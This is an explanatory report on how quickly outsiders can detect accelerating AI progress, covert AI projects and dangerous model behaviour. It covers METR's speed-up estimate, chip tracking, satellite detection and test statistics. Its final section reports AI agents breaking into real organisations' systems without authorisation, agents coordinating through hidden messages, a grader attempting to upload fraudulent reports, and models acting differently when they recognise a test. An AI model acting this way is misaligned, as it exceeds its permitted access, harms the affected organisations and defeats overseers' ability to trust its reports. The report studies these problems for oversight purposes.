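AI does much more of the work of AI development than it used to. At Anthropic, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% by May 2026, according to Dong Jing's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026). Anthropic also reported that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. Outsiders know these numbers only because the company chose to publish them. The numbers measure how much work AI does, which may not show how much faster the company's models are improving. A company could automate most of its coding without improving its models much faster if waiting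 for experiments to finish, for example, were still the slow part.

The best evidence on speed is METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026, which estimated that Anthropic's pace of model improvement had roughly doubled. The finding covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear criteria for success. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed around fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

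The main measurement is an index that combines results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

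METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that the cause is not faster growth in training compute, but less sure about everything else. It also found that, at the time of the assessment, AI could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although Anthropic's researchers had seen "signs of life".

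Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research down. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. Even the full evidence might not settle the matter, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR also acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal, and that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises the redactions.

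Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. This reason serves Anthropic's interests, but it could also be right. Publishing the details of how a company has sped up its research would alert governments to the danger sooner, but it would also help competitors achieve the same speedup. Earlier detection is less useful if the same disclosure brings the point of no return closer. Showing the evidence to a government in confidence would avoid most of this problem.

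### What a doubled pace implies

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' work, according to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that models improve partly because companies use more training compute and partly because they find better algorithms. If compute is growing no faster than before, better algorithms have to supply the whole speed-up. If algorithms used to provide between half and two thirds of progress, they would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

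Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important and experiments get no extra compute, labour has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up, so doubling or tripling the pace takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and Cotra's final estimate is about 10 times as much. At that rate, researchers would do about ten months' work in the month an official might take to make a decision.

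Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about 12, but this is weak support. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report (2026), METR said that Anthropic's staff survey on model use was little evidence about the overall risk. The sample and the wording had problems, and METR had earlier found it hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. Cotra's model is also very simple, and she says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

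AI could increase research labour tenfold without being able to do research by itself. A researcher with a good idea will progress much faster with an assistant that can build and test it overnight, even if the assistant never has a good idea of its own. That may be why METR found a large speed-up even though expert reviewers had rejected the papers that AI agents produced for Kapoor and colleagues. Outsiders' experiments may also understate what the companies can do, because outsiders usually have to use public models while the companies have stronger unreleased ones. The companies also run their models with about 10,000 times as much compute, according to a rough estimate by the forecaster Peter Wildeford that Mowshowitz quotes.

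### A detection lag of 113 days

The METR assessment can also be used to measure one detection lag. In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had considerably sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version expressed more doubt, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The private version's central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

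METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned of this on 5 November, 113 days later, which is about how long METR's time horizon takes to double at the latest rate.

The lag probably did little damage in this case. Readers of the August report already knew that AI was speeding up the research, and the disagreement was about whether the factor was slightly below or slightly above 2. But learning even that much required an eleven-week investigation and an unusually cooperative company, and nobody has published a comparable study of OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

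Well-informed outsiders had expected less. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz says someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one big jump and then continued at its old pace, but that argument fails once unreleased models are included. The delay before release therefore hides the trend as well as postponing news of individual models.

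Mowshowitz was not surprised. He argues that people inside the companies had been saying for some time that progress was accelerating, and that outsiders should have believed them. If he is right, some of the delay came after outsiders had been warned. But outsiders had reason to be cautious, because they could not check these claims and AI companies benefit when investors and customers think their technology is improving quickly.

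### How far it could go

In September 2026 a group of 22 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, argued in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that years of AI progress could happen in months or less (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Their central point, according to GovAI's summary, is that only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, whereas a company can run as many copies of an automated researcher as its chips allow. Dong reports that if AI reached the level of the best human researchers and cost about as much to run as today's leading models, one company's existing compute could support the equivalent of at least several million such researchers.

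Whether this leads to an explosion depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues use a quantity called r, the returns to research effort. In the simplest version, each doubling of all the research ever done makes AI software 2^r times as efficient, and AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run. The time each doubling takes is the time the last one took, multiplied by:

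2^(1/r − 1)

Progress continues at a steady exponential rate if r is 1 and slows if r is below 1, with each doubling taking longer than the last. The paper cites historical studies of three areas of AI research with central estimates of r between about 1.2 and 1.9. At 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before, and progress is ten times as fast after about twenty doublings. At 1.9, each takes 28% less time, and progress is ten times as fast after seven. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI research were fully automated and returns stayed this high, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so that a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

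Those conditions may not hold. The historical estimates come from a period when human researchers had more and more compute for experiments, and a million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to use them. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that growth that heads towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Progress could also accelerate without growing that way. Ord stresses how long each cycle of improvement takes. If each new model takes months to train, even brilliant AI researchers have to wait months for a better model to replace them.

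In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) expect a stronger loop. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation of research in other sectors lead to explosive growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over tasks fast enough. However, part of the effect comes from higher economic output paying for more research. Outsiders would almost certainly notice a company increasing the output of the whole economy, so this scenario is a poor fit for the secret explosion that Stix and colleagues describe.

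*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of the acceleration that METR measured.

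### Whether a company could keep it secret

An intelligence explosion inside a company would be dangerous even if everyone could watch it. It would go unnoticed only if the company withstood several pressures to reveal its AI.

The need for money pushes companies to release their models. Frontier models cost a great deal to train, and a company that never sells anything will struggle to pay for the next one. But it doesn't have to sell access to its best model. Some people told Mills that companies could keep their strongest systems internal and sell products based on them for business, science and mathematics. A customer who buys a new drug or a mathematical proof learns something about the model that produced it, but much less than one who can question it directly.

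Companies also disclose information to investors. Cotra reports that when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it said in its filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In its amended filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A secretive company would have preferred to keep this quiet. But the disclosure is very brief, and a filing written for investors does not have to explain which abilities the models have or what they might do to people who own no shares.

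Employees can leak what they know, as Mills's two dozen sources evidently did, and a company with thousands of employees would probably struggle to hide a dramatic breakthrough from everyone for a year. But the public heard only that unreleased models were far more powerful and hard to control, without measurements that would let a government decide what to do. Automation may also weaken this safeguard over time. If AI systems do most of the research, fewer people need to know about it, and the company can tell the rest less. And if a scheming system has fooled the whole staff, they have nothing to leak. Leaks are therefore a better defence against a company that secretly gathers power than against an AI that its own developers have misjudged. Accidents can help expose such an AI, since several known breaches of outside systems involved models that companies had not released.

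Finally, rivals may be close behind. A company three months ahead of its nearest competitor can't keep a breakthrough to itself for long, because the competitor will probably make the same discovery about three months later. At today's pace, this also limits how much power the leader can gain. This protection weakens if progress accelerates. Suppose the leader's pace rises smoothly to ten times today's over 18 months, and the competitor follows the same path three months later. By the end, the competitor is still three months behind, but the leader's advantage has grown from three months of progress at today's pace to about 25 months of it.

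## Secret projects and what their equipment gives away

A government that develops AI in secret escapes most of the pressures that lead companies to reveal their models. It needs no customers or investors, and it can jail employees who talk. But it still needs a great deal of equipment, which someone has to buy, house, power and cool. A rival's chance of noticing a secret project therefore depends largely on how big the project has to be.

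### What a secret project needs

A secret AI project mainly needs AI chips. Analysts often count these in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Running 10,000 H100s takes about 10 megawatts (MW), roughly what 8,000 American homes use on average. Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, so the building also needs heavy cooling equipment, much of it outdoors.

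A secret AI project leaves signs. Chip purchases appear in sales and customs records. Satellites can photograph construction and cooling equipment, and a power company knows which customers draw 10 MW day and night. The project also needs researchers, who may talk. Algorithms leave the fewest signs, because a researcher can memorize an important idea and take it elsewhere.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how inspectors could use such signs to enforce an international limit on AI development. It argues that inspectors must control any collection of chips large enough to break the agreement. It divides this into three tasks: stopping monitored sites from doing forbidden work, making sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that are anywhere else.

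Koopmanschap and Barten think known methods can control monitored sites. Inspectors could work on site, install cameras, measure power use and rerun declared work to check that the results match. If they still had doubts, they could cut the power to the whole building. New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, and governments could halt production at the known factories if they had to.

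These are judgments about technical feasibility. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal and commercial obstacles, and they don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, although the eight proposals they compare focus more on controlling monitored sites. If governments tracked every new chip, inspectors would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began, but companies would already have sold many millions of chips by then.

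### What satellites and power records can find

Satellites can usually find a site with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide it, mainly because of its cooling equipment. Operators of a 10 MW site typically install rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which only make economic sense above 5 to 10 MW, yet the computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with only 3% of smaller ones, so a small building with an array of towers looks unusual.

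A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 of them fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

Koopmanschap and Barten take their 10 MW limit from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). This is a single analysis with very few small sites and none between 3.2 and 10 MW, so even this classifier's true limit could be well below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public knows about. But Clymer's result is weak evidence of how well anyone could detect disguised sites.

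After recognising a data centre, inspectors would still have to work out whether it was training AI. A 2023 study estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount.

Power records help a little in finding secret data centres, because a data centre's consumption stays high and flat at night, when most commercial buildings use less electricity. But smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency miners also draw power around the clock, and the government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States alone. In these records, a 1 MW data centre resembles a cold-storage warehouse, and a 0.1 MW data centre can't be distinguished from millions of ordinary customers. Investigators also need the utility's cooperation, which a hostile state would block, and a site that generates its own electricity has no utility account to inspect.

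Aircraft and drones can take closer pictures, but only with access to the airspace. Ground sensors can detect vibration from cooling machinery, even underground, but someone has to place them near a site already under suspicion. Monitoring internet traffic reveals little about a single-site training run, because the chips exchange most of their data inside the building.

The importance of a site too small for satellites to detect depends on how much training it could do. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a fixed compute limit. Those limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The table is based on the assumption that each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak.

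| H100-equivalents | Power | Likely cooling equipment | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 7.9 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plant | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plant | 2.9 days | 9.5 months |

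On these assumptions, a ban at 10^27 FLOP would be fairly easy to police, since breaking it within a year takes almost 80,000 H100-equivalents. A ban at 10^24 would be much harder to police, because someone could break it in a month at a site that looks like a hospital from above.

Satellites can also reveal a very large site during its many months of construction, so a rival that notices it can start asking questions before anyone switches on a chip. In that case there may be no detection lag.

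### Following the chips

Investigators can also start from the chips and look for their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the companies that own them. But the facilities Epoch AI has identified house only about 3 million chips, or 15% of the total. The rest aren't necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI looked only for large sites it could verify from public sources.

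Of the 4.5 million chips without an identified owner, 1.12 million are attributable to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They use that figure as a very high upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A million chips would fill ten secret sites of 100,000 chips each, or a hundred sites of 10,000.

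They cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, because enough chips are missing to equip them and the satellite results apply only to undisguised sites. They think a site with 100,000 would be difficult to conceal, but they stress that researchers have barely studied deliberate concealment.

Public sources reveal a lot about sites whose owners have little reason to hide them, even in China. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the intelligence vendor Strider and the American non-profit SCSP, includes a map of Chinese AI data centres. It is harder to track chips that the buyer isn't supposed to have, and American export controls have been testing whether anyone can do so for several years.

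The United States bars the sale of many advanced AI chips to China. In written testimony to Congress in 2025, the policy analyst Gregory Allen reported no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, but said industry sources had told him that large operations were under way by early 2024. In the summer of 2024, journalists interviewed people from eight smuggling networks, each of which showed evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes one reported order of 2,400 Nvidia H100 chips for $120 million, or $50,000 per chip.

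In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that had reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. A commentary, *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), puts the total value of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. If that is right, the shipments C4ADS traced are about 0.13% of the total. At $50,000 each, $10 billion would buy 200,000 H100s, about 1% of the world's frontier chips.

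China's Ministry of State Security also spent at least two years helping companies obtain restricted chips, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in *China's Spy Agency Ran a Secret Two-Year Campaign* (Faisal, 2026). The public found out in November 2026. Western governments presumably knew sooner, since the reporters' sources included American and European intelligence officials, but nobody has said how much sooner.

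Some restricted chips were detected only after they had been used. In February 2026, an American official said that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model on Nvidia's best chip despite the ban, ARY News reported. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reported that in November researchers found "fingerprints" of restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese models. This method can help catch smugglers, but it requires access to the model, which a covert project would not share.

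None of these cases exposed a secret frontier project. The buyers hid where their chips came from, but at least some of them then publicly announced the models they had built. The cases show that a determined state can acquire a large number of chips before the public can document more than a fraction of them.

A project may not need to own chips if it can rent them in another country. Tracking can show that a chip is still in Malaysia, for example, but not who is using it. The Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to American technology in November 2026.

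### People who know

Because hardware is so hard to trace, detecting a secret project depends heavily on whether people talk about it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification. Security features inside chips would record what the chips do, and a second layer would intercept data moving between chips. A third would use sensors to measure power consumption, among other things, so that inspectors could check whether declared work accounts for all of it. The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Satellite images would only supplement these layers.

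Baker and colleagues think each layer could verify compliance by itself if states built it fully, and that together the layers would give inspectors several independent checks. But cheats could probably get around the hardware layers until engineers solve a number of research problems. States could set up the human layers much sooner, and these matter most for hidden sites, because inspectors can't attach sensors to chips they haven't found.

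How well the human layers work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If each person in a project independently has a 1% chance per year of telling a foreign government about it, a project with 500 people has a 99.3% chance of a leak within a year, and one with 50 people has a 39% chance. In practice, these individual chances aren't independent. A state can lower all of them by picking loyal staff and threatening their families. But the forum essay *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* raises the possibility that people become more likely to leak as the development becomes more momentous.

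*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make human sources with firsthand access more important, because it creates a great deal of disinformation and noise even as it makes technical spying easier.

But automation could leave fewer such people, as it could inside companies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, excluding the much larger number of ordinary software engineers. Intelligence agencies could watch a group that size and notice if some of its members disappeared from public view. Once AI systems can do the research, though, a covert project may need little besides chips.

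### How far a hidden project could get

The best-known attempt to estimate the size of a covert project is in *AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and they delay building it until 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast, but it also explores how China might cheat, for example with a secret data centre under a hydroelectric dam.

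They estimate, with 80% confidence, that China could secretly divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China starts a year before the deal, that it is competent at diverting chips, and that the United States is competent at carrying out the plan's policies. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. In the branch about a covert project, the project has about 500,000, or 0.25% of the total.

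That would be an enormous project by today's standards. The estimate also assumes much better tracking than exists now. By Koopmanschap and Barten's rough figure, about 5% of chips would be unaccounted for. Out of 200 million chips, that is 10 million, twenty times as many as the covert project has.

The authors still expect the project to fall behind, because they regard compute as a key driver of AI progress. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research and development, so the open projects together have 200 times as much research compute as the covert one. The plan relies on more compute to improve AI and deliberately holds back algorithmic progress, because ideas can leak to a covert project and chips can't. The authors also think, with less confidence, that someone would very probably discover a project of this size. By 2040 they expect better lie detectors and other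 verification technology to settle the matter.

The last point is optimistic. Scher notes that scientists have not shown that polygraphs are reliable for screening, and a treaty partner would want more than a promise of better tools.

The covert project will fall behind only if the open projects keep advancing. Suppose the compute needed for any given result halves every year, and the covert project gets the better algorithms but no more chips. It would then take 7.6 years to offset a 200-fold compute disadvantage, so in the second half of 2036 the covert project could do what all the world's open research compute could do at the start of 2029. That hardly matters if the open projects have also advanced by 7.6 years. But if the agreement has held them back, the covert project could catch up, and a longer pause gives it more time to do so.

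In the discussion of the scenario, one reader argued that researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm so efficient that it made AI superhuman on modest hardware, and wanted governments to restrict what researchers may tell each other. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If so, a small project can't get far on clever ideas alone, although the figure describes past progress and a different approach to AI might not depend on scale as much. A third reader pointed out that the plan makes such a breakthrough more dangerous, because it suppresses algorithms while building up the world's compute, which leaves far more hardware to run a better algorithm on when someone does find one.

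Restricting publication has its own problem, described in a further reply to the AI Futures Project's critic. If American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could run it in secret. The deal would then hold only if both governments feared the technology too much to use it, even while suspecting that the other might.

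### Experiments too small to find

A project can do dangerous research without building a frontier model. In a 2025 study that Scher cites, Peter Barnett found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less than 8 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, or about 10^21 FLOP. That much hardware fits in a single server and draws about 8 kilowatts. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world.

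Even so, a lone researcher with a server can't necessarily reach the frontier. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the size of the training run. A secret group could generate plenty of candidate ideas on one server, but it would need a lot more compute to find out which ones work at scale, and that would make it easier to catch.

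A secret project might try to run its larger tests on a known cluster that inspectors already monitor. Scher therefore suggests that inspectors check large training runs for methods nobody has seen before, with software doing most of the checking to protect trade secrets. A new algorithm of unexplained origin would be a sign of hidden research. However, this review can't detect a group that has its own large secret cluster.

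A covert project will likely need less compute over time, because better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for a given ability. Better chips also fit the same computing power into a smaller building. If the compute requirement fell by two thirds every year, an ability that takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today would take 10,000 in about two years and 1,000 in about four. The first facility would be difficult to conceal, but analysts probably couldn't distinguish the last from a supermarket in satellite images.

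Governments could lower the legal threshold to keep up, but then they would have far more sites to examine. The same study estimates that there are 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

Decentralised training makes the search harder still. Training normally requires chips to exchange data constantly over very fast connections, so developers put them close together. Newer methods reduce the amount of data exchanged, so chips at separate sites can train one model. A project might then use ten small sites instead of one site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, and a rule about the size of individual sites would not cover it. Consumer graphics cards, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis, might also become usable.

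Spreading out has drawbacks for the project, though. Ten sites need ten buildings and more staff, any of whom might talk. The sites also have to exchange data over outside networks, where an intelligence agency has some chance of noticing traffic that would otherwise stay inside one building.

Scher lists 28 ways to check whether countries are obeying restrictions on AI research. He leaves open which research to ban, and some of the methods prevent violations rather than detect them.

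| Target | Mechanisms | Examples | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants, sting operations | Mostly depend on someone talking or making a mistake |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, AI review of code, advance registration of research plans, monitoring of chip factories | Reveal little about organisations that nobody has declared |
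| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training methods and data, monitoring of what AI systems are working on | Work only on chips that inspectors can monitor |
| Spread of dangerous resources | 3 | Preventing the development or spread of AI that can automate research, securing algorithms and data | Well-resourced states can probably steal from companies |

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest challenge, and expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding covert projects. Making the research illegal would also help. He guesses that effort on frontier AI research would drop to 1–10% of its earlier level, as companies obeyed the law and investors withdrew, but calls this speculative. The ban would do little to deter a government that had decided to break the agreement.

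A state that can search laboratories, read researchers' files and monitor everything an AI is asked to do can use the same powers against dissidents or legitimate research. Baker and colleagues have similar concerns, which is one reason they limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips over several months. This limit protects smaller users, but it also means the proposals don't cover the 8-chip experiments.

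### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Governments have spent decades looking for secret nuclear weapons programmes, with considerable success. Only nine states have the bomb. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) attributes this partly to the difficulty of making fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium at the core of a weapon. Production takes large plants or gives off detectable emissions. Turning the material into a weapon may take only a small laboratory, which is much harder to observe, so inspectors concentrate on the material.

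AI has a similar division. Large training runs, like uranium enrichment, need big industrial facilities and equipment from a handful of suppliers, while research on algorithms resembles weapon design. It makes sense for inspectors to concentrate on chips for the same reason they concentrate on uranium.

AI chips are much less distinctive than nuclear equipment. A reprocessing plant can release telltale substances, whereas a data centre mainly releases heat, as many ordinary buildings do. Companies also have good reasons to own millions of AI chips. Allison and Herzog describe "hedging", in which a state builds up nuclear capability under the legal cover of a civilian programme and puts off the decision to make a weapon. Hedging would be easy with AI. A country could build large data centres openly, rent them to businesses and switch some of them to secret training when it chose, with no change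 visible to satellites.

Nuclear inspectors also largely failed to notice Iraq's extensive secret programme until 1991. They had concentrated on the sites and materials that states declared. Governments afterwards agreed on a protocol that gave inspectors wider access in consenting states, and later revelations about Iran and a Pakistani-led smuggling network prompted better analysis of trade and open sources.

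According to Allison and Herzog, detection tends to improve in jumps, usually after a crisis, while the technologies that help proliferators improve more smoothly. Their model of this race uses made-up starting values and isn't a forecast, but the problem it illustrates would be worse for AI. If the compute needed for a dangerous model shrinks every year, inspectors who improve their methods only after a failure will spend much of the time between failures looking for larger sites than a dangerous project needs.

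Legal powers to inspect can also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member state demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, and that state has no right to refuse. According to Scher, no state has ever exercised this right. Accusing a rival over an unusual roof or a few missing chips is a serious diplomatic step, so a state may suspect a covert project for months before it acts.

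Even a successful inspection would achieve less for AI than it does for nuclear weapons. Inspectors who find a secret enrichment plant can weigh the uranium and remove it. They could also seize the chips in a secret data centre, but someone may already have copied the model's weights to a machine in another country.

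## How long dangerous abilities and behaviour take to notice

Developers sometimes do not notice what their own models can do or have already done. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that their models had broken into outside computer systems weeks or months earlier. Several of the affected organisations had not noticed the break-ins either.

Developers can miss an ability, such as skill at breaking into networks, or a behaviour, such as using that skill without permission. So far they seem to have been better at finding abilities, because a tester can ask a model to show what it can do but has to wait for bad behaviour to appear without being prompted.

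### Why tests lag behind models

A tester can prove that a model has an ability by getting the model to use it, but proving that a model lacks one is much harder. A model that fails a task may be incapable, or the tester may have given it too little time, the wrong tools or badly worded instructions. Developers therefore try to test for dangerous abilities under the conditions most likely to reveal them. According to OpenAI's technical report on its July 2026 incident, the company tested hacking skills with a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It switched off the filters that customers' models run with so that it could measure the limit of its models' abilities.

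Even this setup did not account for agents working together. Each agent had its own task, but the agents found a way to leave one another messages about what they had discovered, so later agents could start where earlier ones had stopped. OpenAI calls this the first known unauthorised attack by a group of AI agents. Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed what the group could do.

Tests can also become too easy to show how much models have improved. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts that the company began testing its models' hacking skills in February 2025 with 40 challenges, and has added harder sets since. Once a model solves all 40, the next one can't score any higher, so a small improvement and a huge one look the same until somebody writes harder challenges. METR ran into this problem with Claude Opus 4.6,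 when it had few tasks left that were hard enough to test the model.

Testers can miss a behaviour because they never create the situation that brings it out. In its September 2026 alignment assessment, Anthropic says it had never given a model a hacking exercise that looked partly real and partly simulated and had no solution within the permitted area. Faulty exercises then put several of its models in roughly that position by accident, and the models attacked real organisations. OpenAI blames its own incident partly on impossible tasks. A tester who wants to measure skill has good reason to remove such tasks, but they are common in ordinary work, such as when a customer asks an agent for a file that doesn't exist.

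### What a clean test result proves

Suppose testers run a model 1,000 times and it never does anything dangerous. If it does something dangerous at a rate of p per run, and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean result is:

(1 − p)^1000

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 0.3%. For n clean runs, the limit is about 3/n, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

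| Runs without a dangerous event | Highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence | Events at that rate in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A thousand test runs without a dangerous event are therefore compatible with 3,000 such events in a million uses. To rule out an expected number above one, testers would have to run the model three times as often as its users do, again without a dangerous event.

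Such behaviour can be rare. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet, and found six, or one in 23,500, in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. A random sample of 1,000 of these runs would have had a 4% chance of including any of the six. At the same rate, a developer would need about 70,000 new runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

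Frequent misbehaviour is much easier to find. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs agents did things on the live internet that nobody had authorised (Bhushan, 2026, *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*). At that rate of 8%, about 35 runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

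The rule of three works only if the test runs resemble the runs people care about. Four of Anthropic's six runs were repeats of a single exercise, whose fictional target shared its name with a real company. A sample of Anthropic's tests would probably have caught the behaviour if it included that exercise several times, and might well have missed it otherwise. The rate also depends on what one counts. When Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, it found seven runs of this severity in all, or one in 69 million. A customer can't use either figure to estimate how often the model will misbehave in ordinary office work.

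The testers must also recognise dangerous events. If they notice only a share s of them, the limit rises to 3/(n × s). If they notice half, 1,000 apparently clean runs allow a rate of up to 0.6%. People can't read millions of transcripts, so developers leave much of this work to AI, with mixed results. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an agent that got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. An automated grader scored the agent's work but did not consistently treat the intrusion as a problem. In October another of OpenAI's graders tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings in an evaluation.

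In training, developers use a grader's scores to decide which behaviour to reinforce, so a grader that fails to detect cheating rewards it as well as undercounting it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks OpenAI's agents may have learned to cheat this way.

### Models that recognise a test, or think they do

A clean result also means less if the model can tell that it is in a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that this had become more common. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it thinks nobody is testing it, and that only a share c of the test runs are realistic enough to convince it. The limit on its rate of misbehaviour in real use is then:

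3/(n × s × c)

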